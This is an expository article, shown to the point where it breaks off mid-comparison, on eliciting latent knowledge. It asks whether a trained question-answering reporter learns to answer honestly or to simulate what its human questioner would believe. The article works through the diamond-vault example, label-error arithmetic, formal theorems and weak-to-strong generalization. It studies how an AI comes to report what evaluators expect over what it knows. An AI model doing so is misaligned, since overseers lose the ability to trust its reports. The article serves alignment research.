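# Whether the smallest or fastest question-answering circuits simulate the questioner

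## Two ways to answer a question and three ways to measure their cost

A machine-learning system that learns to answer questions from people's answers can do well in two ways. It can report what its own information implies about the world, or it can work out what those people would believe and report that. As long as the people judge correctly, both methods give the same answers and get the same test scores. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have asked whether the smallest or fastest system that fits the examples reports on the world or simulates the person asking. The measures of size and speed come from the theory of computation. The standard example concerns a diamond in a vault.

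### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a building called the SmartVault. A camera films a diamond inside. The building has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose forecast videos would be judged good.

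This can go wrong because people judge only the video and never see the room. Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and steals the diamond. The video still shows the diamond in place, so a plan that ends this way gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe, and the ratings don't steer the search away from it.

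But something in the predictor's internal state must correspond to the photograph, or the predictor could not forecast what the camera would show once the photograph covered the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the network, a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. A person, the *questioner*, can then ask whether the diamond is still there. A reliable "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the questioner never understood how the theft worked.

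The reporter has to learn from examples, and people can supply good answers only for nights they understand. So the developers let a weak AI run the vault, one whose plans a person can follow and whose attempts at tampering are crude. People watch and write down what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly on easy nights will also answer honestly on hard ones.

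### What each reporter computes

To see what else the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayesian network. This is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. It also has rules for how probable each value of a variable is, given the variables it depends on. They grant that a real predictor would be much messier, but argue that a training method should also work in this simpler case.

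The predictor first fixes the variables it has been given, which are the video so far and the planned actions. It then computes probabilities for all the others, which might include the diamond's position or the voltage on a wire, and reads off a forecast of the rest of the video. The questioner also has a model of the world, with different and probably coarser variables. After seeing the whole video and the list of actions, the questioner infers what happened and answers from the variables relevant to the question.

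An *honest reporter* translates between the two models. Suppose the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, while the questioner thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The honest reporter searches the points for the diamond, without using the forecast video, and answers according to which of the questioner's categories the diamond's location falls under. On the night of the photograph, it finds the diamond in the bag and answers "no".

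A *questioner simulator* takes only three things from the predictor: the video so far, the actions, and the forecast of the remaining video. It ignores everything else that the predictor has worked out about the room. From those three it computes what the questioner would conclude. Christiano's note *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) writes the questioner's side of this as a formula:

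HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the questioner observes, s is a possible history of the world as the questioner conceives it, and O(s) is what the questioner would observe if s were the real history. The questioner keeps the histories that fit the observations, weighs them by probability, and uses the result to answer q.

Suppose that out of 10,000 nights, the questioner expects 100 open thefts and one perfect trick with a photograph, and expects the diamond to be safe on the other 9,899. The video shows a diamond, which rules out open theft. That leaves 9,899 safe nights against one night of trickery, so the questioner puts the probability that the diamond is there at about 0.9999. The simulator therefore answers "yes", which is wrong on the night of the trick. The questioner's reasoning is correct, and simulating a cleverer questioner with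 the same beliefs and the same video would not help, because the simulator threw away the necessary information, which the predictor had.

| What happens | Honest reporter: is it there? | Questioner simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No |
| A thief tapes up a photograph, and its edge shows | No | No |
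| A thief tapes up a photograph that fits perfectly | No | Yes |

The first three rows describe nights that people can label, and the reporters agree on them. They disagree on the fourth, which careful developers leave out of the training data because nobody watching could label it correctly. (If such nights are included with the wrong label, they favour the simulator.) A developer who ends up with the simulator still has the original problem, because any plan that fools the questioner now produces a reassuring answer as well as a good-looking video.

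The same problem arises in examples other than the diamond. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano considers an AI that buys a stock because it expects a merger, and asks whether it would mention the merger when someone asks what is going on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who labels code snippets as correct or incorrect. Even though every label is right, a model trained on them could have learned either to spot bugs or to predict what the engineer would say. These two strategies would give different answers about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

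Friedl and colleagues define honesty as a weaker standard than truth. An answer is honest if it is the value that the system's own model makes most probable, given what the system observes. It is truthful if it matches the facts. If the predictor missed the photograph altogether, an honest reporter would wrongly answer "yes". The simulator instead gives the most probable value given what the evaluator observes. For simplicity, Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only by seeing too little, though they call this assumption too optimistic. In the vault, the questioner may also lack the concepts to understand what is on the screen.

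Sources use different names for the honest reporter and the questioner simulator. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls them the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". Christiano's note on the naive strategy calls them the "intended policy" and the "instrumental policy", though the latter is a little broader because it covers any answerer that gives whatever earns a good score. Friedl and colleagues call the questioner simulator an "evaluation simulator", because whatever checks the answers need not be a person.

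### Length, size and time

If both reporters fit the training data, something else has to decide between them. That could be their cost, since developers could penalise high-cost reporters, or training might favour low-cost ones anyway. Cost can mean several things, and Christiano and colleagues treat a penalty on complexity and a penalty on computation time as separate proposals, each with its own weaknesses.

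Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007) defines a Boolean circuit as a diagram that leads from input bits to output bits through gates. Each gate performs AND, OR or NOT, and the wires never loop back. *Size* here means the number of gates. (Arora and Barak also count the input nodes, which makes no difference when comparing circuits with the same inputs.) *Depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. For example, a circuit can test whether two bits differ by computing "at least one is 1, and they are not both 1". This takes four gates: an OR, an AND, a NOT, and a final AND to join the two halves. The longest path goes through three of them, so the depth is three. A *minimal circuit* performs its task, to some stated standard, with the fewest gates possible.

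Every gate in a circuit runs once for each input, so size measures the total work. Depth measures how long that work takes if the hardware can evaluate many gates at once.

Unlike a circuit, a program can repeat steps, so a short program can run for a very long time. A program's *description length* is the number of bits needed to write it down, and its *running time* is the number of steps it takes on a given input.

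Suppose a circuit of 100 gates, ten layers deep, computes a rule that turns one string of 20 bits into another, and the task is to apply the rule 1,000 times in a row. A program can state the rule once and add an instruction to repeat it. Writing down each gate takes at most 16 bits: two for its type and seven for each of the two nodes that feed it, since seven bits are enough to number all 120 inputs and gates. The rule therefore takes at most 1,600 bits and the number 1,000 takes ten, so with the loop instruction the program stays under 2,000 bits. A circuit cannot loop, so it needs 1,000 copies of the rule laid end to end, which is 100,000 gates.

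Two other methods give the same results. The first is an irregular shortcut, if the rule happens to allow one, with 10,000 gates in 200 layers and no repeated parts. At about 30 bits per gate, it takes 300,000 bits to write down. The second is a table of every result, computed in advance, which is possible because there are only about a million possible inputs.

| | Description length | Gates | Depth | Steps on an ordinary computer |
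|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | under 2,000 bits | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Irregular shortcut | 300,000 bits | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Stored table | 21 million bits | over 10 million | about 25 | one memory read |

The loop is the simplest of the three, the shortcut is the smallest, and the table is the fastest. The first two measures can diverge without limit. Arora and Barak note that a loop-free circuit can compute anything a chip of C gates computes in T steps, using a number of gates proportional to C times T. If the number of repetitions rises from 1,000 to a million, the program grows by ten bits, while the unrolled circuit grows to 100 million gates.

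It is natural to count only the resources the reporter itself uses, since the predictor has already run and its internal state is available. The choice of measure could still change which way of answering ranks better. Like the loop, a simulated person might be short to describe but slow to run, particularly if the predictor already contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse.

### Where the question came from, and its two parts

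Paul Christiano raised the general form of the question in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a program with its own aims that performs well only because doing so happens to serve them. He suspected that it could not, at least if one selects purely for computational efficiency. In 2021 he applied the idea to question answering, proposing to look for the smallest circuit that reads good answers out of a predictor's internal state.

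He uses "fastest" and "smallest" interchangeably in the 2018 note, which is harmless if every gate counts as one step and nobody may store a table. The difference between either of these and "simplest" matters more. *Open question* points out that almost all realistic learning methods favour short descriptions, and gives the example of weight sharing, where a neural network uses the same stored numbers in many places, much as a program uses a loop. A theorem about minimal circuits would therefore not directly apply to the networks people train.

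For question answering, we need to find out under each measure whether the reporter that minimizes it must contain a model of the questioner and, if it does, whether that model determines the answer.

Finding a model of the questioner inside a reporter would not show that the reporter was dishonest, because even an honest reporter needs to model part of the questioner's mind. It has to know what the questioner counts as "inside the vault" to translate a position in space into an answer, though it does not need the questioner's opinion about where the diamond is. Nor would a proof that the smallest reporter holds no model of the questioner show that it was honest. A reporter that merely checks the forecast video for a diamond-shaped patch of pixels contains no model of anybody's mind, yet on the night of the photograph it answers "yes", exactly as the questioner would.

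## What training on fallible labels rewards

So far we have assumed that the labellers judge every training example correctly, so the honest reporter and the questioner simulator get identical scores. Real labellers make mistakes, and a reporter that predicts those mistakes scores better than one that doesn't.

### Log loss measures agreement with the labels

Developers usually train question-answering models with *log loss*, also known as cross-entropy. The model gives every possible answer a probability, and its loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is in bits: one bit when the model gave the label a probability of 1/2, two bits at 1/4, and zero at 1.

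Consider all the examples that look alike to the model. Let p(y) be the share of them that labellers marked y, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The expected loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the *entropy* of the labels, a measure of how much they vary, and does not depend on q. D(p‖q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the labels and the model's probabilities. It is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t (taking t = q/p and averaging over the labels), and it is zero only when q equals p. The model with the lowest loss therefore assigns each answer the probability that a labeller would give it, whether or not the answer is true.

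Suppose the thief's photograph fits almost perfectly on one kind of video, and nine out of ten labellers write that the diamond is there. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits per video, compared with 5.98 bits for a model that gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 0.99.

Log loss is a standard way to get honest forecasts out of people. It is a *proper scoring rule*, so forecasters scored by it do best by reporting the probabilities they hold. But such rules take the true outcome as an input, as Friedl and colleagues note. If the label replaces the outcome, forecasters do best by reporting their honest probabilities for what the labeller will say.

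### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Mistakes in the labels do not favour the simulator if they are random. Suppose that a faulty keyboard flips 5% of the labels at random. The label for any question is still correct with probability 0.95, so the most likely label is the true answer. An honest reporter needs only one extra number, the error rate, to give its answers a probability of 0.95 and reach the lowest possible loss. That loss is about 28,640 bits over 100,000 yes/no questions. A perfect simulation of the labellers would have the same loss, because the flips are unpredictable.

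Now suppose the mistakes follow a pattern. The vault has a green status light, and labellers answer "yes" whenever it is on, including when a thief has taken the diamond and left the light on. A model whose input includes the light can predict these mistakes, and log loss rewards it for doing so.

Whether a mistake counts as random depends on what the model can observe and work out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, based a general argument on this in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam. Another, User2, presses a button when they see a strawberry there, and the button presses are the labels. A chain of causes leads from the strawberry to the label: the strawberry lies on the pedestal, User2 sees it and takes it for a strawberry, and User2's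 finger presses the button.

The developers want the AI to learn the concept at the start of the chain, but a concept nearer the end fits the labels better. The strawberry affects the label only through User2's judgement and finger, so it can't explain errors introduced at those steps. If User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf lies on the pedestal, a model that includes the control-room floor can explain the label, but no fact about strawberries can. Yudkowsky concludes that for a sufficiently intelligent system the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2".

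An AI has to treat the slip as noise unless it can see the control room. Labels that were good enough for a weak model may therefore favour the wrong concept in a stronger one, and developers might not notice the problem until the model understands people well. Letting the AI run its own tests wouldn't fix this. If it puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal to find out what the button means, User2 presses the button, and the result supports "whatever looks like a strawberry to User2".

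### What a thousand mistakes are worth

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about the most accurate classifier, regardless of its complexity. If we penalize complexity, including a model of User2 helps only if it reduces the loss by more than the penalty it adds, and we can calculate how large that reduction must be.

Suppose labellers get 1% of 100,000 yes/no questions wrong in a predictable way. Suppose also that the predictor's internal state determines the answer to every question, so the honest reporter always has the true answer. It gives that answer a probability of 0.99, the single value that minimizes its total loss. Its loss is then 0.0145 bits on each of the 99,000 correct labels, or 1,435 bits, and 6.64 bits on each of the 1,000 wrong labels, or 6,644 bits. The total is about 8,080 bits, roughly a kilobyte. A simulator that reproduces every label has zero loss. If training minimizes description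 length plus loss, weighted equally per bit, it favours the simulator whenever the simulator's description is less than about 8,080 bits longer than the honest reporter's.

However, a reporter could save those bits in other ways. It could translate honestly and carry a list of the questions that labellers got wrong. Picking out 1,000 questions from 100,000 takes about 8,070 bits, and the instructions for using the list would take more bits than the few it saves. Random mistakes therefore do no harm here, because only a list can reproduce them. A rule takes far fewer bits. If all 1,000 mistakes come from the green light, the reporter needs some 20 bits to point to the light among a million variables in the predictor, and perhaps 80 more for the instruction to answer "yes" when it is on.

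| Reporter | Description beyond the honest reporter's (bits) | Loss on the labels (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 8,080 | 8,080 |
| Honest, with a list of the mistakes | about 8,070, plus instructions | 0 | about 8,080 |
| Honest, with a rule for the green light | about 100 | 0 | about 100 |
| Questioner simulator | d | 0 | d |

Here d is the length of the simulator minus the length of the honest reporter. It could be negative if simulating a person takes a shorter description than translating the predictor's concepts.

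Christiano and colleagues write that if the labeller ever makes a mistake, training would favour the simulator. The table suggests two qualifications. First, correctly predicting a single one-off mistake in 100,000 labels saves about 18 bits, too few to specify much of a model of User2. Second, even when mistakes are frequent enough to rule out the plain honest reporter, training may favour an honest reporter with an added rule that copies the labellers' known bad habit. That reporter still answers "no" on the night of the perfect photograph, provided that the green light is off. The simulator does better when labellers have many unrelated bad habits, because the honest reporter needs a separate rule for each, while one simulation of the labeller covers them all.

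The number of bits that can be saved by predicting the labellers' mistakes grows with the data. With ten million questions and the same 1% of mistakes, the possible saving is 808,000 bits, while the description of the labellers stays the same length. So collecting more labels of the same quality makes the honest reporter fare worse against a model that simulates the labellers.

Whether the smallest circuit can be honest depends partly on how closely it must match the labels. In the example, the honest circuit agrees with 99% of the labels, so it just passes a 99% standard. It fails a 99.9% standard, which allows only 100 disagreements, so any circuit that passes must reproduce at least 900 of the 1,000 mistakes. The smallest circuit that meets this standard therefore can't be honest, however small an honest circuit could be.

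Loosening the standard is also unsafe. If labellers write "yes" on 99% of nights, a circuit that always outputs "yes" meets a 99% standard with practically no gates. Developers can balance the questions to prevent this, but a circuit may still disagree with the labels on any 1,000 questions. The honest circuit uses all 1,000 disagreements where the labellers are wrong. A smaller circuit could match some of the labellers' mistakes and get rare, difficult nights wrong instead. Whether the smallest circuit that "answers well" is honest therefore depends on how accurate it must be and whose labels are used to measure that accuracy.

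### Two theorems about capable answerers

Friedl and colleagues prove two general results that don't depend on invented numbers like those in the arithmetic above. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with separate nodes for facts about the world, the AI's decision, and its reward. Here the decision is an answer to a question. An evaluator makes its best guess about the truth from what it can observe, and the answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An AI is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward in all of them.

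Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make *learnable mistakes* during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable AI is dishonest in this case. Training rewards the AI for matching the evaluator, so a capable AI gives the evaluator's verdict. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved earlier that an AI that adapts well enough to changes in its environment must have learned an accurate model of that environment. The verdict it gives therefore differs from the answer that is most probable under its own model.

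The result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided that the best way of answering changes when the probabilities in the environment change, and that the answer doesn't affect anything in the world that goes on to affect the reward. The AI and the evaluator must also share the same variables, which sets aside the problem of translating between different concepts.

This definition of a mistake is narrower than the one that matters for log loss. If labellers on the night shift get 30% of some recognizable kind of question wrong, their most likely verdict is still correct. An AI rewarded for matching them therefore does best by answering truthfully, so the mistake isn't learnable in this sense. Under log loss, a model does better by lowering its probability for the true answer to 0.7 on such questions from the night shift, though it still gives that answer the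 highest probability.

Friedl and colleagues call every AI covered by Theorem 5.1 an evaluation simulator, but their proof shows only that a capable AI gives the wrong answer to a training question on which the evaluator's most likely verdict is wrong. That answer makes the AI dishonest, since an honest AI has to be honest every time. The honest reporter with the green-light rule also fits this description, although it doesn't simulate anyone.

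Theorem 5.2 deals with perfect labels. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some elsewhere. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between AIs that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, stating the truth and matching the evaluator. The same answers achieve both goals in training, so an AI that pursues the second gets a perfect score, and an indifferent strategy doesn't rule it out. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome.

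Theorem 5.2 applies only to indifferent training, which leaves a large gap. Friedl and colleagues' example of training that isn't indifferent is a run that stops only when the AI reaches a certain level of capability, which separates good performers from bad ones. A penalty on size or running time goes further, because it separates two AIs that perform equally well. Unless the two receive the same penalty, the training isn't indifferent and the theorem doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues' summary of their result doesn't apply either, because it covers only training strategies that depend on the AI's behaviour, and the number of gates in a circuit isn't part of its behaviour.

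The gap may be harder to use than it looks. By their definition, a strategy is indifferent between two AIs if it might produce either "for all the developers know". If developers penalize size without knowing which reporter is smaller, their strategy is still indifferent. For the theorem not to apply, they need an argument that the honest reporter is smaller. If the penalty happens to favour the simulator, it makes failure likely instead of just possible.

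A penalty also weakens Theorem 5.1, which concerns AIs that earn the maximum reward, because a system penalized for its size may do better by giving up a little reward. In the 100,000-question example, the honest reporter is still favored if every way of predicting the mistakes takes more than 8,080 bits.

### Students that cannot fit the mistakes

A different way to protect honesty is to use a reporter that is unable to express the labellers' mistakes. The mathematics comes from work on *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong "student" model learns from the labels of a weaker "supervisor" and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound on the student's error for tasks where the answer is a number and the loss is the squared difference:

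error of student ≤ error of supervisor − misfit

The student's and supervisor's errors are their mean squared distances from the truth. The *misfit* is the mean squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The theorem assumes that the student chooses from a *convex* set of functions, one that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. It also assumes that the set contains the true function and that the student finds the member closest to the labels. Because the set is convex, the lines from that member to the labels and to the true function meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the true function is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's function to each of them. Charikar and colleagues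 also prove a version in which the set contains only an approximation to the true function and the student sees a finite sample, with error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the sample grows.

Suppose the true answer is a number x that averages zero and has a mean square of 100. The supervisor exaggerates every answer by 10%, and also adds 1 on even-numbered questions and subtracts 1 on odd-numbered ones. Each mistake has a mean square of 1, so if question numbers are unrelated to x, the supervisor's error is 2. Suppose also that the student can learn only multiples of x. Its best fit to the labels is 1.1x, which keeps the full exaggeration but drops the alternating mistake, so its misfit and error are both 1.

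Both mistakes are perfectly predictable, but the student avoids one of them because none of the functions available to it can reproduce that mistake. If the student could read the question numbers, it would fit the labels exactly. The misfit would then be zero, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. A reporter powerful enough to simulate its labellers is in the same position.

The theorem needs a convex set of functions, and the functions that circuits of at most N gates can compute do not form one. Averaging the outputs of two such circuits generally takes both circuits, and so about 2N gates. Charikar and colleagues have in mind the common practice of training only the last, linear layer of a network, for which the set is convex. Even a linear reporter could copy the labellers if the predictor already represented what they will think, because the reporter could read that too.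 The bound also covers only average error on the kind of examples the student trained on, so it gives no guarantee for the night of the perfect photograph.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the theorem to classification by splitting log loss into entropy and divergence. Their student minimizes D(q‖p), the reverse of the divergence D(p‖q) used in ordinary training. Typical sets of classifiers aren't convex, so they train a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends the proof to divergences but keeps the convexity condition. Reversing the divergence doesn't help if the student can fit everything, because the divergence in either direction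 is zero only when the student matches the labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop both convexity and the requirement that the student's set contain the truth. They treat the supervisor as one draw from the many supervisors that training could have produced, and average the errors over these draws. Their inequality has the same form as before, plus an error term that vanishes when the student's answers match the average answers of the supervisors that could have led to that student. For one kind of linear regression, they prove that a sufficiently large student matches this average, while its misfit with any individual supervisor stays above zero.

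That is encouraging about size, since in this case a larger student doesn't simply copy its supervisor. But the gain in this ideal case equals the supervisors' spread around their average. Averaging removes only the mistakes that supervisors don't share. When a photograph covers the camera lens, every labeller sees the same convincing video, so they share most of the error.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the point precise for students that learn by a linear rule from several supervisors. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The supervisors' accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the student's. In one pair of cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent the largest part of their error and 3 when it can't.

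Comparing supervisors doesn't reveal which case applies, because an error they all make produces no disagreement. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs and all the supervisors' labels are identical but the truth differs. Learning from a particular supervisor reduces the squared error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. No method that uses only the supervisors' labels can tell these worlds apart, but a modest number of clean labels is enough to do so. The number needed to choose how much weight each supervisor should get depends on how many supervisors there are and how their errors relate, not on the size of the student's representation. For the vault, a clean label is the known truth about a night that fools the labellers. Developers could obtain some by staging thefts, since whoever taped up the photograph would know where the diamond is, but they could stage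 only the tricks they can think of.

### Repairing the labels

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues write that if training rewards a reporter for matching human answers exactly, every arbitrary habit in those answers favours the simulator. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than some alternative. If the labels are nearly perfect, an honest answer should almost never lose such a comparison. Probabilities are hard to judge this way. If the diamond stayed where it was, for example, a forecast of 10% that it would stay isn't unambiguously worse than a forecast of 90%. They think developers can get around this by drawing many definite outcomes from the model and judging those.

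With a forgiving loss, only confident mistakes cause harm. To reduce such mistakes, the appendix proposes training AI critics to point out how a labeller might be wrong. Labellers who become unsure would then leave the question out. In the earlier example, if critics persuaded labellers to drop 950 of the 1,000 questions they got wrong, the remaining 50 mistakes would be worth about 620 bits under log loss, down from 8,080. Christiano and colleagues expect critics to find this fairly easy, because an AI that can predict both the truth and the human judgement has the information it needs to find where they differ.

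"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses error rates of about one in a billion, at which developers could collect a billion labels and expect no more than one mistake. By the same arithmetic, one mistake in a billion labels is worth about 31 bits. The paper describes that rate as achievable with realistic care, at least for questions on which people are confident, though taking that much care with every label might cost too much. Needing less data would also help, because if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. But some ways of learning from less data, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, could also make the simulator easier to learn. In the hardest cases, the honest reporter may be complicated enough to need a lot of data.

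Their last proposal is to look for the few labels that make training produce the simulator instead of the honest reporter. If so few examples make the difference, each must have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers questions where the two disagree. Developers could estimate each example's effect from the gradients of the loss, then relabel the worst ones more carefully or discard them. To do this, they need some questions, kept out of the training data, on which they know the two reporters would disagree.

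At best, these repairs remove the simulator's advantage without giving the honest reporter one. Plain training could select the simulator even if every label were right. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues consider *inductive bias*, a training method's tendency to pick one of several models that fit equally well, a more fundamental obstacle than the data errors that Yudkowsky stressed. They also see many promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, but fewer ways to correct a bias in the wrong direction.

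The two positions overlap, since the Arbital article also considers restricting what the AI can learn, for example by letting it learn the concept of a strawberry reasonably well and then keeping the concept from becoming more complex. Yudkowsky worries that the AI could still learn a model of User2 in the form of some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal. A strict enough limit on complexity might rule this out, as long as the intended concept fits within the limit and the one that models User2 doesn't.

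Christiano and colleagues add that we can't know how accurate the labels must be until we know how strongly training favours one reporter over the other. If a penalty on length puts the honest reporter ahead by 10,000 bits, it stays ahead despite the 8,080 bits of mistakes in the example. If the lead is only 1,000 bits, critics must first help improve the labels. If the simulator is shorter than the honest reporter, it stays ahead even when the labels are perfect.

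## Which answerer is shorter to describe

From here on, we assume that the labels are perfect. Both reporters have zero loss on the training questions, so if developers add a penalty on description length, training selects the shorter one. A real penalty would only approximate length. Christiano and colleagues mention stopping training early and weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero. They expect the same counterexample to defeat all such penalties, so we can simply compare the reporters' lengths in bits.

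### What each description contains

A simulator's description has three parts: the questioner's model of the world, a procedure for drawing inferences in that model, and instructions for reading the observations out of the predictor. An honest reporter's description contains a rule for each of the questioner's concepts, which computes that concept from the predictor's variables. Christiano's note *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* treats these rules as a single correspondence c, which turns a history s′ in the predictor's terms into a history in the questioner's terms:

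IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

P′ and O′ are the predictor's counterparts of the questioner's P and O. The formula for HumanAnswer uses the same function Answer, so its length cancels. This leaves the length of c to compare with the total length of P, O and the inference procedure.

At first sight c looks shorter, because it only has to specify where each concept is found, while P also has to specify how every concept bears on the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the questioner's model is a Bayesian network of 1,000 yes/no variables, each depending on five others. For each variable, naming the five takes 50 bits, and a table with an eight-bit probability for each of their 32 combinations takes 256, so the model needs about 306,000 bits. Suppose also that the predictor has a million variables and each human concept amounts to a simple test on two of them,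 such as whether they are equal. A rule for finding one concept then takes about 45 bits, so the whole translation takes about 45,000, roughly a seventh of the simulator's length.

Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question. An honest reporter that only has to find the diamond needs one rule of 45 bits, whereas Christiano and colleagues argue that a simulator needs the entire human model to answer any question well. This may overstate the honest reporter's advantage, since a simulator could leave out whatever never affects the questioner's opinion about diamonds. A single-question reporter would still be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

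### A translation that keeps getting longer

The simulator's length depends on the questioner, and the translation's length depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from the questioner's. Christiano and colleagues build their counterexample on this difference, using a reporter that must count the people in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the rule for finding people may be fairly short. If it represents molecules, the reporter must also specify how molecules make up bodies, and a predictor that represents atoms or fields adds further layers. The simulator stays the same length in every case because it uses only the forecast video, which the predictor produces anyway.

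In the example, if each layer adds 50,000 bits to the translation, the honest reporter has the longer description by the sixth layer, at 345,000 bits. Asking only one question delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it.

Christiano and colleagues concede that this ladder is unrealistic and that it must end somewhere, since the physical world is only finitely complex. They think a real predictor might forecast events from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual believes, and they don't expect it to differ from people mainly by using deeper physics. They worry most about a messy mismatch, where people would not recognize the predictor's internal quantities as concepts at all. They already find it plausible that translation is complicated for existing neural networks. Some of it may still be simple, since *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work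 that found information about truth along single linear directions in a model's activations.

A predictor with a short description can still require a long translation. It could consist of a few physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms. In a worked example set in Conway's Game of Life, the translation gets longer as the familiar objects span more cells.

In the online discussion of the report, one reader objected that the simulator would grow too. Some proposals give the questioner AI assistants, so a simulator would have to imitate a person who has learned as much as the assistants can teach. More computing power would improve the assistants along with the predictor. One of the report's authors agreed that this could happen but doubted that it would add description length indefinitely. The best scientific picture of the world that people can reach may have limited complexity.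 The assistants would also probably share the predictor's parameters, because training them separately is expensive, and they would then contain little that the predictor didn't.

A second exchange concerned whether the problem could be solved at all if an honest translation can be arbitrarily complex. The author replied that the reporter might grow without limit and yet remain a small fraction of the predictor, perhaps 0.1%. If a predictor is defined as knowing something only when it uses that information to improve its forecasts, there is some hope that the honest reporter is no more complex than the predictor plus a term that depends only on the human model. That exchange was mainly about computation. A similar limit on length would mean that adding an honest reporter would not make the whole system much larger, but it would not make the honest reporter the shorter of the two answerers.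 In a trillion-bit predictor, 0.1% is a billion bits, while the questioner in the example takes 306,000 bits.

### Descriptions that leave work to the computer

All these figures count rules and tables written out in full. Description length ignores running time, so the shortest program might instead contain instructions for computing those rules and tables.

An honest reporter could store a few facts that identify the right translation and then search for it. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that reasons about quarks. The reporter stores the facts that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and searches for a function of the quarks that fits them, so it doesn't need a list of the quark arrangements that count as diamond. This could be shorter than the simulator, which has to contain everything the questioner believes about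 diamonds. But "whatever the questioner would take for a diamond on video" also fits those facts. The description therefore has to rule that function out, and nobody knows whether there is a short way to do so.

The simulator's description can also be shortened. Christiano remarks in the note on mismatches that the predictor's model and the correspondence c together mostly imply a model in human terms. A simulator could therefore contain c, an instruction to use c to derive the questioner's model from the predictor's, and a list of corrections where their beliefs differ. If there are few corrections, the simulator in the example shrinks from 306,000 bits to not much more than the translation's 45,000. So with unlimited running time, both the honest reporter's early lead and the simulator's later one are less certain than the first count suggests.

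### When the predictor already models people

A predictor of a world with people in it has to forecast what they will say. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) argues that this could make the simulator very short to describe. In its example, a model watches several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home.

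An honest reporter and a simulator would both contain the same model of the world here, so only the remaining parts matter. Write K(A | B) for the length of the shortest program that produces A when B is available for free. The comparison is then between

K(simulator | predictor) and K(translator | predictor).

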